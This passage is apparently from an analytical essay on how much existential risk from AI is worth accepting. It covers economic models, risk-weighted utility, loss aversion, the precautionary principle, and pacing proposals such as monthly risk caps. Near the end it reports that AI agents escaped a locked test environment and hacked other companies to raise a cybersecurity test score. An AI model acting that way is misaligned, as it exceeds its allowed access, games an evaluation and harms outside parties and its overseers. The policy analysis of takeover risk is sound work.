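At a curvature of 2, infinite wealth justifies hardly more risk than fast growth does. In Jones's model, the value of a year of life is then 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's American average. A year is worth 6 at today's standard of living, 6.5 at twice that standard, and 6.9 at ten times. Unlimited wealth would raise the value to 7, only a sixth more than today, while an additional year of life would add 6 even at today's standard.

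This is why lower mortality changes the answer so much. Jones says lower mortality is "in the same units" as existential risk, since a person can die of cancer or of an AI takeover and cares about the total chance of dying. He does assume that extra years keep their value, apart from a small discount for time. That assumption has some support, because the estimates Bostrom cites for the curvature for years of life are 0.15 to 0.35, while economists mostly use 1 or more for consumption. Accelerationists therefore have a much better case when they promise cures than when they promise abundance.

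The table describes Americans, however. At a curvature of 2, a year of life is worth six times yearly consumption to the average American but only two and a half times to someone who consumes half as much. Poorer people should therefore be willing to take a larger risk to become rich, and most of the world is poorer than the United States. A rich country that refused the gamble on everyone's behalf would be applying its own tolerance for risk to people who have more to gain.

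In this model, at a curvature of 2, giving the distant future more weight lowers the acceptable risk for infinite wealth alone from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because all later generations would live longer too. The 91 percent figure is so high partly because fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example, where the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, Jones finds that a utilitarian would accept a risk of up to 50 percent.

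Like Bostrom's 97 percent, these limits come from comparing adopting now with never adopting. Jones agrees that waiting may be best while safety research can still lower the risk, and that his limits apply only once research can no longer do so.

### From 45 percent to one in 87,000

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a far more cautious result with similar tools in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They imagine a planner who acts for all of humanity and discounts the future by 3 percent a year. AI would raise economic growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, but might kill everyone as soon as it took over. With a curvature of 1.5, which they consider realistic, the planner should accept a risk of at most 0.28 percent. The limit is 45 percent with a curvature of 1 and about one in 87,000 with a curvature of 2. With a curvature of 0.7, any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable.

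The superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38 percent and the AI researchers' medians of 5 and 10 percent all lie between 0.28 and 45 percent. Two economists who accepted the same estimate could therefore disagree about what to do only because one used a curvature of 1 and the other 1.5. Growiec and Prettner call applying such curves to extinction "uncharted territory". Researchers estimate curvature from how people save, work and insure themselves, and nobody knows whether it is right to use the same number for a choice about the survival of humanity.

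The 0.28 percent limit also depends on how rich people already are. In this model, life has no value at bare subsistence, and the published results fit only if people today consume about 47,000 times that much. At that level, consuming more adds almost no value. If people consumed a hundred times subsistence instead, the same calculation would make a risk of about 6 percent acceptable. The main results also leave out cures, the benefit whose value levels off least. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that including lower mortality would favour the gamble, but an accelerationist has good reason to reject a limit that leaves it out.

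The second question is how much the planner would pay to remove the danger if AI were coming anyway. With a curvature of 1, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of all consumption, every year for ever, to eliminate a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. The planner would accept so large a loss because, with 30 percent annual growth, people left with an eighth of their consumption would be back at today's level in about seven years, and far above it soon afterwards. By comparison, the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020. That figure is old, and the planner's willingness to pay for safety doesn't show that spending more would achieve it.

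Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes that last difficulty into account. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per person. In his main example, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Half of that risk cannot be removed, and spending a full year's national income would remove half of the rest. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of national income on safety each year for ten years, even if nobody cares about future generations. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, the figure rises to 29.5 percent.

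Jones has no data on how well safety spending works, so he repeats the calculation ten million times with different assumptions. On average, the best level of spending is 8.1 percent of national income. It is zero in a third of the cases, because the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it, but at least 1 percent in 65 percent of them. An accelerationist could accept this conclusion more easily than a pause, since the spending need not delay any cures. The conclusion also doesn't depend on counting a death from AI as worse than a death from disease, because Jones values each at $10 million.

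### Giving the worst outcomes extra weight

A person can be cautious about risk even when each additional unit of a good is worth as much to them as the last. *Choosing a future for humanity*, a Cardiff University blog post, describes a choice between two bird reserves. One is certain to protect ten new species. The other has a 60 percent chance of protecting twenty and a 40 percent chance of protecting none, for an average of twelve. Many people would choose the certain ten, and might do so even if they valued the twentieth species as much as the first.

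The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that permits this choice, called risk-weighted expected utility. Suppose a gamble has a worse outcome worth *a* and a better one worth *b*, and the chance of the better one is *p*. Its value is

*a* + *r*(*p*) × (*b* − *a*),

where *r* is a function that expresses the person's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) is simply *p*, the result is ordinary expected value. If *r*(*p*) is *p*², a 60 percent chance counts as only 36 percent. The risky reserve is then worth 0.36 × 20, or 7.2 species, and the certain ten are better. Applied to Bostrom's choice between 40 years and 1,400, the same function lowers the bound from 97 to 83 percent.

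Unlike diminishing returns, this theory can make a risk of extinction worse than an equal expected number of separate deaths. If a tenth of humanity is certain to die, 90 percent of people survive. If everyone has a 10 percent chance of dying together, the expected number of survivors is the same, but with *r*(*p*) = *p*² the prospect is only as good as 81 percent surviving for certain. On this weighting, a delay that cuts the risk of extinction from 10 to 5 percent is worth about 740 million lives instead of the unweighted 400 million. That is more than the 496 million lives lost to the ten-year delay in the earlier example with an 80 percent chance of cures, and the weighting would shrink that loss too, because the cures belong to the better outcomes.

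Jones's models ignore the difference between scattered deaths and a disaster that kills everyone, though he notes that many people feel it should count. Growiec and Prettner mention that this feeling may have evolved because a group can recover from scattered deaths by having more children, but not from losing everyone. For someone who cares only about people now alive, though, it is hard to say who benefits from giving the disaster extra weight, since each person has the same 10 percent chance of dying either way. The natural explanation is that people also want humanity to continue, but someone who has already counted future generations would count that wish twice by adding the extra weight.

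According to *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long run future*, Buchak thinks that people who choose on behalf of others should avoid risk by default. This seems a sensible rule for a company deciding whether to launch a system that could kill eight billion people who were never asked. The paper objects to applying the rule to the distant future, because nobody has found a way to combine people's attitudes to risk when the choice also determines how many people there will be. The rule is therefore best supported when the case for caution concerns only people alive today.

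Extending it may give an unwelcome result. In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, the philosopher Pettigrew (2022) points out that a long future might contain vast misery instead of vast happiness, and that efforts to secure a happy one also raise the chance of a miserable one. Suppose a trillion happy lives are worth 1, a trillion miserable lives −1 and painless extinction 0. If survival brings a 60 percent chance of the happy future and a 40 percent chance of the miserable one, its expected value is 0.2, which is better than extinction. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², its value is −1 + 0.36 × 2, or −0.28, which is worse than extinction. Survival would then be better only if the chance of the happy future were above about 71 percent.

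A later version of the argument, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2024), concludes that theories of this kind sometimes favour hastening extinction. Many readers will take that as proof that one of the premises is wrong, and Pettigrew is undecided. A reply, *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, argues that even very risk-averse people might do better to reduce the dangers of the future directly than to make sure there is no future. It adds that present choices affect which people will exist and what attitudes to risk they will have, so there are no settled attitudes to respect.

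Advocates of caution can still use the theory, but it may not support the policy they want. It gives the most weight to the worst outcome, and a tyranny that kept billions in permanent misery would be worse than extinction. Someone who thinks superintelligence makes this more likely has a strong reason to go slowly, but someone who thinks the worldwide surveillance needed to enforce a pause would lead to such a tyranny has an equally strong reason to oppose the pause.

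### Would you take the opposite trade?

Some of the extra weight people give to losses comes from loss aversion rather than from utility curves or theories of risk. Loss aversion is the tendency to mind a loss more than one would enjoy an equal gain, with both measured from whatever one regards as normal. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. When the researchers described the programmes by how many people would be saved, 72 percent chose the certain option. When they described the same programmes by how many would die, 78 percent chose the gamble.

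No sound principle can recommend both choices, because the same people live and die under either description. The finding applies to AI because anyone can describe a delay as losing the people AI would have cured or as protecting the people it might have killed.

Bostrom and Ord proposed a test for this kind of bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006), an article mainly about whether people should enhance human intelligence. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase something and also bad to reduce it, they should explain why the present amount happens to be about right. There may be a good explanation, but if they have none, they are probably just attached to the way things are.

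Applied to AI, the test compares two trades. One brings superintelligence forward by a year and adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of extinction. The other postpones it by a year and removes 0.1 points. Among people now alive, a 0.1-point change in risk amounts to 8 million expected deaths, while about 62 million people die each year. Someone who counts only the living, and thinks superintelligence would prevent more than about 13 percent of deaths, should therefore take the faster trade and refuse the slower one. Someone who counts future generations equally, and expects humanity to have more than about 900 good years ahead, should do the opposite, which is just as consistent.

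Refusing both trades needs an explanation, and loss aversion provides one. Someone who counts every loss double will refuse both unless either the year or the reduction in risk is worth at least twice as much as the other. Diminishing returns don't explain the refusals, because even a steep curve is almost straight over a short stretch, so a year gained is worth nearly the same as a year lost. Buchak's weighting doesn't explain them either, because it values the 0.1 points almost equally whether the risk rises or falls.

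Someone could reasonably oppose both speeding AI up and slowing it down, because any deliberate change of pace has drawbacks, such as wasted investment or inspectors in data centres, that could outweigh a small gain. To check whether this is the reason, Bostrom and Ord suggest imagining that some outside event has already made the change. Suppose an earthquake destroys several chip factories and postpones superintelligence by a year, which lowers the risk by 0.1 points. Anyone who had opposed a deliberate delay because it would lead to deaths should now want governments to help AI catch up, as long as catching up has few drawbacks. If they don't, they probably cared more about keeping the schedule unchanged than about preventing those deaths.

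For example, 27 percent of researchers in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey felt most optimistic about AI continuing at its then-current speed. AI has since sped up considerably. Those who still prefer the 2023 pace should now want AI to slow down, and those who prefer today's pace should be able to say what changed their minds. If they can't, they may favour whatever pace they are used to.

Accelerationists can fail the test too. Barnett refuses a ten-year delay that would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. By the same reasoning, he should accept an extra percentage point of risk to bring superintelligence forward by ten years, if that were possible. An accelerationist who refuses both trades is treating the expected arrival date as something people already have, much as an advocate of caution may treat today's safety.

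### The weights that survive

Diminishing returns pass the test because they depend on how much people would have in total, regardless of where they start. They justify accepting much less risk for an AI that brings only wealth than for one that also brings long lives. Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes also passes, at least for people who will apply that weight to lasting misery as readily as to extinction. But philosophers still disagree about whether the extra weight is rational, so it is a weak basis for telling others they must accept a pause.

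Giving a fixed extra weight to deaths from AI, but not to deaths from disease, needs a different defence. If the only reason for it is that disease is familiar and AI is new, it is attachment to the status quo. Someone could argue instead that killing people is worse than letting them die, which is a serious moral view and would pass the test. But that view is about what people do to one another, and it doesn't automatically favour caution. A government that denies a dying patient a treatment by forbidding it is doing something to that patient, and anyone who holds this view has to decide whether that is closer to killing or to letting die.

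## How policy assigns the burden of proof

Nobody has settled how much a loss should count against an equal gain, but governments still have to decide what AI developers may do. They often do this by giving one side the burden of proof. That choice matters more for superintelligence than for most technologies, because neither side can prove much about a machine that doesn't exist yet. Whichever side has the burden will fail to meet it, so requiring developers to prove that superintelligence will be safe bans it, while requiring the government to prove that it will be dangerous lets anyone build it.

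Comparing expected values puts the burden of proof on neither side. In the earlier example of building now or later, a safe system brought a gain of 100 and a dangerous one a loss of 500. If the only choice were to build now or never, officials should refuse when the chance of danger is above 100 ÷ (100 + 500), or about 17 percent. By that rule, they would be wrong to allow a system with a 50 percent chance of being dangerous because nobody had proved it dangerous, or to forbid one with a 1 percent chance because nobody had proved it safe.

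### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle has several versions, which place very different requirements on governments. The best known, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, bars governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This is a weak version, because it rules out only one reason for inaction and doesn't specify how much safety a government should aim for.

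Strong versions of the precautionary principle reverse the burden of proof. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites the United Nations' World Charter for Nature, under which activities "should not proceed" when people don't fully understand their possible harms. Under a 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic, states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste at sea had to supply studies showing that it would do no harm. Such rules make sense because, as a judge pointed out in a case about French nuclear tests, the party creating a danger may hold most of the information about it. AI companies certainly know more about their unreleased models than officials do.

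The Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) criticizes nearly every version of the precautionary principle for treating innovation as "guilty until proven innocent". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raises a deeper objection, that precaution against one risk can create another. If a government bans superintelligence because it might end humanity, an engineered pandemic that a superintelligence could have stopped might end humanity instead. Nobody fully understands either danger, so the strong version of the principle forbids both launching a superintelligence and banning it.

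The Rio version mostly avoids this objection, because a government can apply it to AI's possible benefits as well as its possible catastrophes. Uncertainty is then no excuse for neglecting cheap safeguards against an AI takeover or cheap ways of getting any cures AI develops to patients.

Sunstein also makes an exception that his admirers in the AI debate tend to leave out. As Druzin and colleagues point out, he accepts precaution against a possible catastrophe when nobody can assign it a probability, and he recommends a large margin of safety. But this "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" clearly favors one option only if the other is much more likely to lead to catastrophe. Accelerationists who think delay leaves humanity exposed to other dangers will say the principle applies to delay as well.

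### Certain benefits and disputed dangers

The legal scholar McGinnis (2022), in *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat*, sees an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk at present:

1. AI is certain to bring substantial benefits, and regulation would hold them back.
2. Experts do not agree that AI threatens humanity's existence, and any such threat is neither imminent nor probable.
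3. Regulators can't tell which lines of research would create the threat.
4. National rules would help hostile states, and nobody could verify an international ban.
5. Governments should therefore subsidise AI that poses no existential threat, and learn about the dangers as it develops.

Steps 3 and 5 are hard to reconcile. If officials can't recognise dangerous research well enough to restrict it, they will also struggle to recognise harmless research well enough to subsidise it.

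McGinnis asks for much stronger evidence of harm than of benefit. To justify regulation, a danger has to be probable, near and widely accepted, while the benefits count as certain because AI has already been useful. But if frontier development slowed, people would keep the AI they already use and wait longer for the further benefits of more advanced systems, which are uncertain.

Law & Liberty's *AI's Future*, an essay that makes much the same case, has a similar problem. It reasonably asks why regulators should discount the benefits of innovation more than the risks of harm. It then counts protection from asteroids and climate change among AI's possible benefits, although nobody can yet describe how AI would deflect an asteroid. Yet it dismisses an AI takeover partly because nobody can yet describe how that would happen.

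The essay is more convincing about officials' incentives. People blame an official who licenses a product that causes trouble, but hardly anyone notices when an official blocks a great invention. A licensing agency will therefore tend to be too strict about ordinary accidents. Whether it would also be too strict about extinction is less clear, since nobody would be left to blame the official.

The claim that the danger is not imminent has also become harder to defend. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. This was far less serious than a takeover, but it gives regulators a mechanism to study. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate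 of acceleration, said afterwards that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt.

### A duty to regulate

Contrary to McGinnis, Druzin and colleagues conclude that states have a duty to regulate AI now. They argue that precaution has become a general principle of international law and that states must protect the right to life, even against threats that science has not confirmed. They add that many leading experts think AI might cause human extinction and that nobody can rule it out.

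This sets a low standard of evidence for harm, because credible experts must support the claim of a threat but need not agree on its probability. The benefits of AI, which the paper calls immense, hardly affect the decision to act, because the paper recommends cost-effective measures without requiring that their benefits exceed their costs. Suppose two policies would each lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and one costs half as much as the other. A cost-effectiveness test would select the cheaper policy even if it meant giving up every cure that AI could bring, while a cost-benefit test might reject both.

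International law also gives limited support for reversing the burden of proof. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that lawyers still disagreed about whether precaution was a general principle of international law, and in 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to read one treaty's precautionary approach as reversing the burden. Druzin and colleagues admit that the reversal lacks sufficient international support but favour it anyway. They would keep AI products off the market until people fully understand the possible harms, including any existential threat, which is a standard no developer could meet.

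The right to life is also a reason to pursue AI's speculative benefits. Druzin and colleagues themselves cite a UNESCO recommendation that encourages states to use AI to improve health and protect life. It is hard to see why the right would require a state to act on unproven threats to its citizens' lives but let it ignore unproven ways of saving them.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, defends precaution with maximin, the rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Computer scientists had argued in the newsletter AI Snake Oil that the state should not restrict freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Tokson replies that this standard would invalidate a huge share of existing law, and he is right that governments often act on estimates they can't verify. But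 maximin selects the same policy whether the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent or 50, and however large the benefits are. If the worst outcome of delay is also extinction, maximin gives no basis for choosing.

Timing is another argument for acting on weak evidence. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares AI to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best early, when officials know least. By the time they understand the disease, it may have spread too far to contain. In an interview with Wiblin, the policy analyst Dean Ball says that governments should instead let a problem take shape before they regulate it, because early rules are hard to change and could cause the outcomes they were meant to prevent. The argument for acting early is stronger for measures that a government can easily reverse.

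Ball's record shows that the content of a rule can matter as much as its timing. He opposed SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, but supports its successor, SB 53. SB 1047 would have put the burden of proof between the extremes. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, but not to prove that their models were safe.

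Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, argues that anyone who proposes a rule should compare it with realistic alternatives and account for its drawbacks. Zhang says that the world is risky with or without AI, and that a government may handle the risks worse than companies do. This test is sound, but it also applies to accelerationists, who can't compare flawed regulators with idealized companies that always fix their faults in time.

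Sarma and colleagues apply a similar test to what they call the "asymmetry of costs". If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, dangerous systems could spread without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, early preparation will have paid for testing facilities and skilled staff that are useful anyway. Preparing too early therefore seems a much smaller mistake than preparing too late.

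They then warn that this reasoning can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending, since people can defend every additional safety measure by mentioning a catastrophe. The harms of too much caution are also easy to overlook. Rules may favour large companies over small ones or hold back defensive uses of AI, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. So the asymmetry is a good argument for hiring people who can test AI models but a poor one for a ten-year pause, which could do great harm even if the danger never appears.

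Sarma and colleagues also suggest that different policies should require different evidence. Security rules should be based on what a model has been shown to do before its release, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. Help for displaced workers can wait until the effects on jobs are measurable, if governments set up the programmes in advance. Under this approach, a government can start acting without an estimate of the probability of extinction.

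### A monthly allowance of risk

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If governments are that slow, they have to prepare before they are sure. Willison reports that in July 2026, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI, which they said the world still lacks, but they did not ask for a pause. The asymmetry of consequences does support this sort of preparation.

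AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* followed about a week later with four options:

- A temporary pause, during which companies use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research that companies publish.
- A ban on using the newest models for AI research, so that only models at least nine months old, for instance, could help build their successors.
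- A cap on the existential risk that each company may create, for example 1 percent a month, with independent assessors estimating the risk.

The ban on new models is unusual in that people who doubt that rapid AI self-improvement is possible can accept it without anyone having to prove them wrong. They can expect it to slow progress only a little, because it slows progress a lot only if AI is about to improve itself rapidly.

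The AI Futures Project thinks the risk cap is the best option in principle. In its worked example, full-speed development from AI that automates all coding to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. The cap would lower that chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies that each used their full allowance of 1 percent risk per month would together run a risk of about 42 percent over 18 months and about 60 percent over 30 months. A monthly cap therefore limits the total risk only if the number of dangerous months is also limited.

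A limit of 1 percent a month is very lax by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The AI limit, spread evenly over a month, allows about 14,000 times as much risk per hour, and the failure would be far worse than an air crash. The AI Futures Project accepts such a high limit because it doubts that the United States could do much better alone without losing its lead.

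The cap also relies on assessors who can estimate the risk. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press them for favourable results, and a government could use their judgements to punish a company it disliked. Minimum shares of computing power are cruder, but compliance is easier to check.

### When both promises can be kept

Advocates of a risk cap promise to limit danger, and most also promise to limit delay. Gan works out when a regulator can keep both promises, which depends on how productive safety research is. Amodei argues that today's models make this research far more productive than it was a few years ago, but nobody has measured its productivity.

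In Gan's main scenario, the most advanced model would be 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows if nobody did any safety research. Researchers therefore have to halve the danger almost six times. If a laboratory devoted all its computing power to safety, and the research were as productive as the scenario assumes, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task at least 17.2. If productivity is a fraction *a* of the assumed level, the minimum time becomes

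17.2 ÷ *a* months.

Development takes 18 months at full speed, and a rival's progress allows 12 months of delay, so the regulator has 30 months. No policy can satisfy both promises if *a* is below about 0.57. The year-late schedule described earlier satisfies them if *a* is at least 0.69 and all the spare computing power goes to safety research.

This policy cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent, but customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two years. If the regulator knew that safety research was as productive as the scenario assumes, a pause of seven and a half months would be enough, and customers would lose only 4.1 percent.

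These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, including the 75 percent and the 18 months. Gan also derives the productivity of safety research from the project's guess that regulation could reduce the risk to 40 percent.

Gan doesn't weigh the lost services against the lower risk, and the services don't include lives that earlier cures would have saved. We can make a rough comparison for people now alive by scaling all the danger in the model up or down together. Gan says this leaves the required productivity unchanged if the cap changes in proportion. The bottom two rows use the median estimates of AI researchers and superforecasters.

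| Risk at full speed | Risk under the policy | Expected lives saved, of 8 billion | Most lives a year's delay could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 8% | 5.4 billion | 62 million |
| 5% | 0.3% | 375 million | 62 million |
| 0.38% | 0.02% | 29 million | 62 million |

The delay is worthwhile at 5 percent even if superintelligence would have prevented every death that year. At 0.38 percent, it is worthwhile only if superintelligence would have prevented fewer than about half of those deaths.

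If safety research proves less productive than the regulator assumed, the regulator can't keep both the risk cap and the deadline. Enforcing the cap makes people wait longer for the benefits, while enforcing the deadline exposes them to more danger. Fixed shares of computing power also expose people to more danger, because they set the pace of development regardless of what researchers learn about safety. The choice of rule therefore determines who will suffer if the regulator's assumption is wrong.

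A rival country can undermine either rule. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, finds that a risk cap in the leading country can lower that country's own risk but raise the world's if another country keeps racing. The cap slows the leader most near the end of the race, so the rival can catch up when systems are very capable. An agreement between the two countries avoids this, but each must convince the other that it isn't cheating. That becomes harder as computing power grows, because a secret project could overtake the paused systems sooner. In Gan's example, both countries have reason to cooperate for about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much. Both periods are shorter than the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's plan.

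### What Washington asks developers to show

On paper, American policy requires very little of developers. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Developers don't have to prove that a model is safe.

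In practice the government has been much stricter. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. Fortune (2026) reports that officials then found similar capabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release and offer the model in restricted tiers. The Lawfare analysis describes the result as a de facto licensing system.

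Officials acted on what the models could do, as Sarma and colleagues recommend for security rules, without waiting for an estimate of the chance of extinction. But a developer can't easily tell what evidence would satisfy them. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without a published standard, nobody outside the government can check whether officials treat rival companies alike, how much danger they will accept, or whether they consider what patients and other users lose while a model is held back.
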